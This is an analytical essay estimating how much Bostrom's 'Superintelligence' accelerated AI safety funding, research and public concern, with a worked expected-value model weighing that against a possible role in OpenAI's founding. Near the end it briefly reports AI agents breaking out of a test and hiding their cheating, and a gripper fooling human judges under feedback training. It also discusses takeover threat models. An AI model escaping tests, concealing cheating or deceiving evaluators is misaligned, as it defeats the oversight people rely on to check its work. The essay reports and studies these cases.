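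Price introduced Tallinn to Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, and the three founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge. Its website went up in June 2012, and the public launch that November attracted a lot of interest. Price told Hebden (2015), in *Playing with Technological Dominoes*, that they had filled the advisory board with highly respected people "to counter any perception of flakiness". He thought AI risk had become much more mainstream in the previous two years, partly thanks to the centre.

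For years, though, the centre was mostly a website and a list of distinguished names. The founders had announced it before they had premises or long-term funding, according to a 2013 progress report, *Update on the establishment of Cambridge's Centre for Study*. Its acting manager worked at FHI and managed the centre part-time, and Bostrom was a lead applicant on its first big grant proposal. In April 2015 it still had no premises, and its first three researchers were due to start that summer. It also divided its attention among AI, engineered viruses and climate change. The centre could reassure academics that the subject was respectable, but it had no AI research programme.

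FLI moved faster, holding its launch at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on 24 May 2014, some six weeks before the book came out. Tallinn spoke about the long-term future of AI, and the panel, chaired by the actor Alan Alda, also covered synthetic biology, personal genetics and jobs (Tegmark, 2014, *FLI launch event @ MIT*). Future of Life Institute's *Our history* lists the Puerto Rico conference, seven months later, as the institute's next milestone. FLI had the founders, donors and contacts to hold such a meeting without the book, so its conference is the most likely replacement for the book's effect on researchers.

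These substitutes overlapped a great deal. Tallinn co-founded both institutes (CSER, *A new existential risk reduction organisation has launched in Cambridge, Massachusetts*, 2014). Hawking, Tegmark and Russell were on the Cambridge centre's advisory board when they published their article, according to the University of Cambridge (2014), and Bostrom was on it too. In September 2015 he joined Price and Russell at an event for British members of parliament, and a month later he and Tegmark spoke at the United Nations, as Conn reports.

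That overlap makes the substitutes less reliable than you would expect from their number. Suppose four of them each had a 40 per cent chance of getting AI researchers to take a public position by the end of 2016. If their chances were independent, the probability that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.6⁴, or about 87 per cent. If whatever made researchers ignore one made them ignore all four, the probability would be only 40 per cent. The real figure is between the two, probably in the upper half of that range, because Russell could reach colleagues who would never have listened to Tallinn.

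### Barrat's book, nine months earlier

James Barrat, who made documentaries for National Geographic and PBS, published *Our Final Invention: Artificial Intelligence and the End of the Human Era* on 1 October 2013. The book makes an argument similar to Bostrom's, drawing on MIRI's ideas and interviews with AI researchers. It received some press coverage, including a *Washington Post* column, but no major donor or founder of an AI company is known to have acted because of it. This suggests that not just any warning about superintelligence would have had the effect Bostrom's did in 2014.

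Musk's support alone can't explain the difference, since The Christian Science Monitor's *Elon Musk* (4 August 2014) reported that he recommended both Barrat's book and Bostrom's. That week Musk's tweet about *Superintelligence* had thousands of retweets and favourites, and CSER's *Elon Musk warns of dangers from artificial intelligence* (2014) noted that reporters were now mentioning FHI and the Cambridge centre. Bostrom's timing was better, because Musk spoke up a month after *Superintelligence* appeared, when shops and reviewers still treated it as new. It was 17th on the *New York Times* list of science bestsellers that August.

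The two books also drew praise from different people. Two of the three endorsements on BookBrowse's *Our Final Invention* page came from a former president of MIRI and its director at the time. Russell, Rees and Tegmark all endorsed Bostrom's book. A sceptical AI researcher could dismiss MIRI's leaders as people who were already worried, but it was harder to dismiss Russell, who co-wrote the field's standard textbook.

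Interest in advanced AI grew in the nine months between the two books. In October 2013, the risk researcher Seth Baum wrote in a review of Barrat's book that human-level AI was "essentially never in the news". Then Google bought DeepMind, Hollywood made a film about superintelligence and Hawking published his article. But Barrat's book was still on sale in August 2014. If timing alone explained why Bostrom's had more influence, the new interest should have helped both books, yet Altman and Gates chose to recommend Bostrom's.

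Rigour probably explains much of that choice. In the *Scientific American* review *Our Final Invention*, Baum praised Barrat's clear prose but counted only about half a chapter on what anyone could do about the danger. Bostrom spent several chapters on possible control methods and their flaws, which gave researchers something to work on. In *The Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a review in *Strategic Studies Quarterly*, Allison Berke found that Barrat dwelt on who would build such machines and why, while Bostrom supplied a vocabulary that let optimists and pessimists debate the same questions. Berke also thought Bostrom's book was more demanding to read. For the general public, Barrat's was arguably the better introduction.

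Oxford's name helped, but it wasn't enough by itself. Bostrom had worked there for years, and his 2012 article on the same theses drew much less attention. The name mattered most when attached to a full-length argument, which experts might feel obliged to answer. Karnofsky was waiting to see whether they had a good reply. He would have learned very little if they had ignored a documentary-maker's book, since experts ignore most popular books about their field.

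So rigour seems to have mattered most to researchers and funders, who had Oxford's name and the professors' endorsements as evidence of it. Timing seems to have mattered most to the press. Without *Superintelligence*, Musk might well have tweeted about Barrat's book and made it a bestseller. The public would have heard much the same warning, but Karnofsky and the AI profession would have had less reason to change their minds.

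### AlphaGo, GPT-3 and ChatGPT

Progress in AI could also have alarmed people without any author's warning. Russell told GiveWell that concern had already grown over the previous few years as developments came faster. Three later events were much more dramatic, but each reached a different audience.

In March 2016, twenty months after the book came out, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. Many experts had expected that to take about another decade, so the match gave people reason to doubt experts' timetables. But a program that only plays Go poses no obvious threat to people's lives, and AlphaGo probably made more people excited about AI than afraid of it.

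GPT-3 followed in 2020 and mattered most to people who worked on AI or paid close attention to it. OpenAI at first let only selected users try it, and most of the public never did. British fears of extinction from AI had still barely risen by early 2022.

ChatGPT reached a huge audience, and public concern rose within months. Some researchers whom the book had not convinced also changed their minds after its release. Yoshua Bengio, one of the early doubters, signed FLI's call in March 2023 for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. Geoffrey Hinton left Google that May to speak freely about the dangers. Seeing what AI could already do apparently influenced both men more than reading predictions about it.

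But somebody had to write the statements they signed. FLI organised the call for a pause and, in October 2025, a call to prohibit superintelligence. The Center for AI Safety organised the May 2023 statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. doc.surf's *Jaan Tallinn* lists Tallinn among the signatories of all three. FLI existed before Bostrom's book, so at least two of these statements could have appeared without it. If nobody had prepared the argument, ChatGPT might have set off a debate about jobs and cheating at school, and extinction might have come up much later.

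ChatGPT is also a less independent substitute for the book than AlphaGo, because OpenAI, which made GPT-3 and ChatGPT, might not have existed without *Superintelligence*. On the earlier estimates, there is about a 10 per cent chance that the book was necessary to OpenAI, and without the company a chatbot as good as ChatGPT would have arrived about eighteen months later. The expected delay to the public's alarm is therefore 0.1 × 18 months, or just under two months.

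### A book for a world that already knew

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on 16 September 2025. It is shorter and blunter than Bostrom's book and calls for an international halt to superintelligence development. It reached the *New York Times* bestseller lists, and thezvi's *AI #134*, a newsletter from that week, mentions a subway advertisement for it. Barrat published his second book about AI, *The Intelligence Explosion*, on the same day, but it again had much less visible effect, so good timing alone is not enough to make a warning effective.

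Readers in 2025 could already see what capable machines did. In the week the book came out, an OpenAI system solved all twelve problems at the world finals of a university programming contest, where the best human team solved eleven. That made the argument easier to believe, but it also left the authors competing with the news for attention.

The book also entered an existing political quarrel. On 15 September, the day before it went on sale, Thiel suggested in a talk that the Antichrist would be "someone like Greta or Eliezer", as Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel Thinks the Antichrist Is Someone Like This AI Doomer* reports from recordings. He meant the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg and Yudkowsky, whose institute he had once funded. Yudkowsky, whom AI researchers could ignore in 2014, had become well known enough by 2025 for a billionaire to denounce him.

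Politicians have since moved towards the ban called for in the book, most clearly in Sanders and Casar's bill, but its sponsors cite recent incidents as their reasons. The book may have made a ban easier to discuss, but it may equally have sold well because many readers already wanted one.

The greatest difference from 2014 is the size of the field. Musk's $10 million was nearly six times what everyone spent on AI safety in 2014. If a reader of the 2025 book had given the same amount that year, it would have added less than 2 per cent to the roughly $566 million from the main philanthropic funders. Bostrom's book could therefore have a greater effect by persuading a single reader, though the newer book may have reached more people in its first weeks.

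### Why the substitutes might have fallen short

Russell and Hawking might have achieved much less without a long book to point to. After Musk's tweet, commentators tried to debunk fears of AI by listing what machines still couldn't do. Brundage objected that this missed Bostrom's point, which was that making such systems safe could take so long that work should start decades ahead. A short newspaper article leaves little room to answer such replies in advance, but Bostrom had a whole book. Price is a counterexample, because he already knew the arguments and changed his mind about them when he met a credible person who believed them. Both kinds of persuasion probably mattered, and the book made it easier for credible people to say they believed the arguments.

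Russell's plan suggests how slowly funding might have arrived. If his retreat had taken place in early 2015 and "a few years" meant three, large public grants would have begun in 2018, about two and a half years after FLI announced its first awards. Musk's money let researchers start without waiting for a published framework. He might have donated without Bostrom's book, since he was already afraid before July 2014, but he would still have needed a pool of respectable applicants to fund.

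An early delay can also compound. Spending on AI safety doubled in 2016. If that growth had started a year later, the field would have ended 2016 at half its actual size, with half as many people to train new recruits. This is the best reason to think a short delay in 2015 might still have mattered when ChatGPT arrived.

### How long the delay would have been

The earlier estimate of a little over one year still seems right for funding, since Russell's interview shows that Karnofsky was already getting the expert testimony he wanted.

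The delay for researchers is harder to judge. It can be measured from January 2015, when leading AI scientists signed the open letter in Puerto Rico, to the date when a similar group would have taken a similar step without the book. There is perhaps a 50 per cent chance that FLI would have brought them together about six months later, and perhaps a 35 per cent chance that they would have waited about eighteen months, until AlphaGo and the first research agendas written in the language of machine learning. In the remaining 15 per cent of cases, they would have waited about five years, until GPT-3. The average delay is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.35 × 1.5 + 0.15 × 5, or about 1.5 years, and about half of that comes from the five-year case. If Russell was certain to have succeeded by 2016, the estimate falls to less than a year.

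Most of today's researchers entered the field after ChatGPT, so little of that delay would remain in 2026, except that the earliest recruits would have less experience. Public concern would hardly have changed, because it rose in response to advances in the technology.

| Effect | What would have replaced the book | Plausible delay | Best guess | Delay left in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money: first substantial grants for AI safety | Open Philanthropy's own investigation, helped by Russell | 6 months to 3 years | Just over 1 year | A few months |
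| Researchers: leading AI scientists publicly support safety work | FLI's conference, or failing that AlphaGo and GPT-3 | 6 months to 5 years | 18 months | A few months |
| Public concern: many more people fear extinction from AI | ChatGPT, or a later chatbot if OpenAI never existed | None to 18 months | 2 months | About 1 month |

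## A worked estimate of the book's net effect

The book probably gave AI safety work a head start of a year or more, and it may have helped to bring OpenAI into existence. Weighing one effect against the other takes a common unit and a rule for adding up:

*N* = Σ (*a* × *v*) + Σ (Δ*p* × *D*)

*N* is the book's net effect, and Σ means "add up over all the channels". The first sum covers advances. For each, *a* is the number of years the book gained and *v* is the value of gaining one year. The second covers forks. For each, Δ*p* is the change the book made in the probability of an event, and *D* is the value of the world with that event minus its value without it. *D* is negative if the event made the world worse.

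The estimate should include each consequence only once. OpenAI's *D* already includes Anthropic and the public alarm that followed ChatGPT, so neither should be a separate item.

### An illustrative calculation

The values in this example are invented. Starting AI safety work one year earlier counts as +1, and the book is assumed to have brought the start forward by 1.5 years, which is close to the earlier estimates for grants and researchers. OpenAI's existence counts as −10, meaning it did as much harm as a ten-year head start would have done good. If each year of head start lowers the chance of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, then OpenAI raised it by one percentage point.

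The head start is worth 1.5 × 1 = 1.5. If the book raised the chance of OpenAI's founding by 15 percentage points, the expected harm from that increase is 0.15 × 10 = 1.5, and the book's net effect is zero. At 5 points the net effect is +1, and at 30 points it is −1.5. The table repeats the calculation for people who think better of OpenAI.

| Rise in the chance of OpenAI's founding | OpenAI worth −10 | OpenAI worth −2 | OpenAI worth +2 |
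|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | +1.0 | +1.4 | +1.6 |
| 10 points | +0.5 | +1.3 | +1.7 |
| 15 points | 0 | +1.2 | +1.8 |
| 30 points | −1.5 | +0.9 | +2.1 |
| Break-even | 15 points | 75 points | None |

If OpenAI is worth −10, the sign of the book's net effect depends on how much the book contributed to OpenAI's founding in 2015. The earlier best guess, a 10 per cent chance that the book was necessary, gives +0.5, while the more pessimistic 21 per cent gives −0.6. If OpenAI is worth −2, the book did harm only if it raised the chance of the founding by more than 75 percentage points, and nothing in the record supports a figure that high. If OpenAI is worth +2, a larger role in the founding makes the book's net effect more positive. OpenAI's value therefore matters most, because it determines whether the book's role in the founding can change the sign.

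The result of +0.5 is an average of two very different possibilities. If the book was not necessary to OpenAI, its effect was +1.5. If it was, the effect was 1.5 − 10 = −8.5. Weighting these at 90 and 10 per cent gives +0.5. If these values are right, the book probably did a little good but may have done a great deal of harm.

The example also omits the possibility that the book hastened the founding of a company that would have existed anyway. If the book brought OpenAI's founding forward by three months, and each year earlier is worth −1, the net effect falls from +0.5 to +0.25.

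### The standards people use

People disagree about OpenAI's value partly because they judge it by different standards. Many longtermists ask only whether it made an existential catastrophe more or less likely. On that view, speed has little value in itself, because a future that could last millions of years loses almost nothing by starting a decade late. Delay is still risky, since a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could ruin the future in the meantime. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) therefore recommends launching AGI once another year of safety work would reduce the risk of catastrophe by no more than a year's exposure to other dangers would increase it.

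Others care mainly about people alive today. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, works out what follows if only they count. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal disease, since about 170,000 people die every day without it. In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, which is how long they would live if their yearly risk of dying stayed at that of a healthy 20-year-old. Launching at once lengthens the average life if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, where *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone. That is true for any risk below about 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be one in three.

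Waiting can be better still if it makes the launch safer. In Bostrom's basic timing model, people should wait until the risk has fallen to (*m*₀ − *m*₁) ÷ (*m*₀ + *r*), where *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, which he sets at 2.5 and 0.07 per cent, and *r* is the yearly rate at which safety work shrinks the risk. If the risk starts at 20 per cent and shrinks by a tenth each year, people should launch after eight months, when it reaches about 19 per cent. Someone who cared only about avoiding an existential catastrophe would wait much longer. If other dangers had a 0.1 per cent chance of ruining the future each year, that person would wait 29 years, until the risk from AI had fallen to about 1 per cent.

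The eight-month figure rests on a simplification. Bostrom gets 2.5 per cent by spreading deaths evenly over time, but the actual toll of 170,000 deaths a day is less than 0.8 per cent of the world's population a year. At that rate, the formula gives a launch at about 6 per cent, after roughly a decade. Even people who care only about the living may therefore have reason to wait longer than the basic model implies.

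The two views can give opposite answers about OpenAI. Suppose it brought superintelligence forward by nine months, as guessed earlier for today's systems, and that superintelligence would end most deaths. About 47 million people, or 0.6 per cent of everyone alive, would then live to benefit instead of dying before it arrived. If OpenAI also raised the chance of extinction by 0.3 percentage points, it did more good than harm to people alive today but was harmful by the standard of existential risk.

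Critics such as O'Sullivan use yet another standard, which is how AI companies affect workers, citizens and the distribution of power now. OpenAI's value is uncertain by this standard too. It gave Google a serious rival, but it also became one of the few companies with enormous influence over a technology that more than a billion people use. Early safety work is worth much less by this standard, and O'Sullivan would count some of it as a distraction. Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst-off favours faster development, because the old, the sick and the poor have the least to lose and the most to gain. But he sets aside who would control the technology and profit from it, which is the critics' main concern.

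### The case for OpenAI and the case against it

The best argument that OpenAI made the world safer assumes that someone would have built large language models anyway. If so, it was better to get them early, before cheaper hardware could make progress dangerously sudden. Bostrom gives this kind of "overhang" as one reason a pause could backfire. Another is that people would miss the chance to get used to weaker systems, which OpenAI's products gave them.

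OpenAI also put people who had thought about catastrophe in charge of a leading laboratory. In an interview published by Coda Story in late 2025, Bostrom said it was striking that many early members of the leading laboratories had worried about alignment for years, unlike the typical technology founder. "I think we've been quite lucky so far," he said. Without OpenAI, Google would probably have led the field, and its co-founder Larry Page had dismissed such worries.

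The best argument against OpenAI also rests on the assumption that Google would otherwise have led, but holds that this lead was worth protecting because Google could have used part of it to pause for safety work. Bostrom considers this kind of pause relatively attractive because it needs no new regulator and ends when a rival catches up. He adds that nobody can now tell who is ahead, and that any lead amounts to a few months. He told Coda Story that with ten or twenty groups competing, someone will always be willing to cut more corners. OpenAI and the companies its former members founded are among those groups, and ChatGPT's success attracted money for others.

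On this view, the founders' good intentions did not last. Quillette notes that researchers who resigned from OpenAI accused it of neglecting safety. One of them, Jan Leike, had helped lead its work on controlling superintelligence. When he left in May 2024, he wrote that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products".

The disagreement depends heavily on what Google would have done with a long lead. It kept its early chatbots from the public, which suggests some patience, but it worried more about embarrassing mistakes than about extinction. The disagreement also depends on whether weak systems teach people what they need to know about strong ones. If a superintelligence would fail in ways that no chatbot does, early experience with chatbots was worth less than OpenAI's defenders think. Someone who trusts Google and doubts the lessons of chatbots could reasonably choose a value near −10,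 and someone with the opposite views could choose +2.

### What Bostrom has said since 2024

In 2024 Bostrom told Ough that it was "too early to tell" what FHI's effect had been, as with the French Revolution, because its work had set off reactions and counter-reactions and nobody could know how they would end. He was surer that FHI had helped people start thinking sooner about the questions it studied, which he considered a gain if it is better for humanity to deliberate than not to. Ough himself raised the possibility that executives such as Altman might have been less aware of the power of AGI if Bostrom had described it less vividly.

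Bostrom has not withdrawn the book's warning. He told Ough there had been "no fundamental shift" in his thinking, although his 2024 book, *Deep Utopia*, is about a future in which AI goes well. In Raskin's *Interview with Nick Bostrom*, he called researchers' current difficulties with alignment "an unfortunate vindication" and said it would have been better if he had been wrong. *The Man Who Proposed Simulation Theory Has a Dire Warning* (Al-Sibai, 2025) describes him as a "fretful optimist" who is not necessarily against AGI.

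He also worries that people could become too frightened. In a late 2023 interview with UnHerd, which *Bostrom Goes Unheard* quotes at length, he said it would be tragic if people never developed advanced AI, and he feared that stigma might build up until a ban became permanent. When asked whether he regretted his focus on risk, he said yes, and some readers announced that he had recanted. But he considered a permanent ban unlikely and still wanted slightly more concern than there was. Rob Bensinger of MIRI agreed that never building AGI would be a catastrophe, but thought society was far more likely to do too little about the risk than too much.

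A permanent ban would be another fork, and even a tiny change in its probability could matter. Extinction is worth −1,000 in the example's units. If a permanent ban were equally bad, and the book raised the chance of one by 0.05 percentage points, that would cancel the net effect of +0.5. The fear that could lead to a ban could also prevent a catastrophe, so the book's effect through that fear might be positive.

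In his 2026 paper, Bostrom argues that developers should move quickly towards AGI and be ready to pause for months, or perhaps a few years, before they deploy it fully. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He lists fourteen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. A pause could come too early and make people unwilling to try again, or push the work into military programmes and less scrupulous countries. If nobody heeds calls for a pause and no disaster follows, people may stop believing later warnings. If he is right, OpenAI did less harm by speeding up AI than its critics believe, and more harm by adding competitors, who make the final pause harder.

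Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* upset some of his admirers. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, called it a case for accelerationism, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. But the paper considers only the interests of people alive today. In a note introducing the online version, Bostrom warned that other important factors would affect the best date for superintelligence. In the online discussion, he added that he would not, all things considered, endorse judging the date by those interests alone.

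In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), Bostrom had already weighed reasons for speeding up superintelligence against reasons for slowing it down. According to Shortform's *#2525*, he said on Joe Rogan's podcast in July 2026 that a brief slowdown just before superintelligence could make it much safer, but he doubted that competitors would slow down voluntarily.

### Whether early safety work kept its value

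The head start is worth +1 a year only if the work people did with it was still useful once AI turned out to be language models. Much early research assumed that a programmer would write down the machine's goal, whereas language models learn much of what people want from text. That makes it easier to tell a machine what its makers mean, but does not ensure that it will act accordingly. Bostrom recognized in the book that a machine could fully understand its makers' intentions and still pursue the goal they had actually given it.

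Oxford's REF case study claims that the book developed many of the core concepts of alignment research, including the orthogonality thesis and a classification of possible systems. Part of that classification has aged well. Quillette counts ChatGPT as one of Bostrom's "oracles", which answer questions, and the customised versions that can take actions as "genies", which carry out commands. But a classification is useful mainly if it helps researchers make systems safer. Seth Baum told Ough that the idea of a single system escaping and taking over the world now seemed outmoded, because developers were building many systems, though he added that it might come to seem right again. Since then, OpenAI's agents have broken out of a test and tried to hide their cheating, which fits what Bostrom wrote about deception but not his idea of a single dominant machine.

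Owain Evans and two younger researchers at FHI built a test of whether language models tell the truth, and Ough reports that major developers still use it. But Carla Cremer, another former FHI scholar, told Ough that a good part of the institute's research was low-quality and perhaps even harmful.

Bostrom's own paper gives a reason to value early work less. Before AGI exists, researchers don't know which methods will produce it, so he expects only moderate progress. Once they have the real system, he expects a "safety windfall", with very fast progress for weeks or months and fairly fast progress for about another year. A year of research in 2015 would then be worth much less than a year with the finished system. Recruiting people early is still valuable, because someone who started in 2015 has had a decade to learn the field and can train others to use the windfall.

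Learning from human feedback is the most successful early method and the hardest to judge. People compare two of a system's outputs and choose the better one. A second model learns to predict their choices, and the system is then trained to score well with that model. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind used about 900 such comparisons to teach a simulated figure to do a backflip, a movement that is hard to specify in code. Ough notes that Leike and Paul Christiano, who both worked on it, had earlier spent time at FHI. FHI would have existed without the book, so the book deserves at most a small share of the credit.

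The method made language models safer and more useful. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. Such models were better at following instructions and could learn to refuse dangerous requests. The same training made ChatGPT pleasant enough to attract a mass audience, which helped start the rush that followed. Companies had strong commercial reasons to make their models follow instructions, so they would probably have found something similar before long.

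Its obvious weakness as a safety method is that it rewards whatever people approve of. The robotic gripper that Garfinkel cited could fool its human judges because they were watching through a camera. The problem gets worse when a system does work that people can't check. Safety techniques can also tempt developers to take risks they would otherwise avoid. Binder argues that selfish developers would accept a larger gamble than is good for humanity, so spreading such techniques may not always make a catastrophe less likely. For example, a developer that would have waited at a 30 per cent risk might launch at 10 per cent, even though waiting longer could have reduced the risk to 1 per cent.

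If early work kept only a fifth of its value, the 1.5-year head start would be worth 0.3. The book would then break even at 3 percentage points instead of 15 if OpenAI is worth −10, and at 15 instead of 75 if OpenAI is worth −2.
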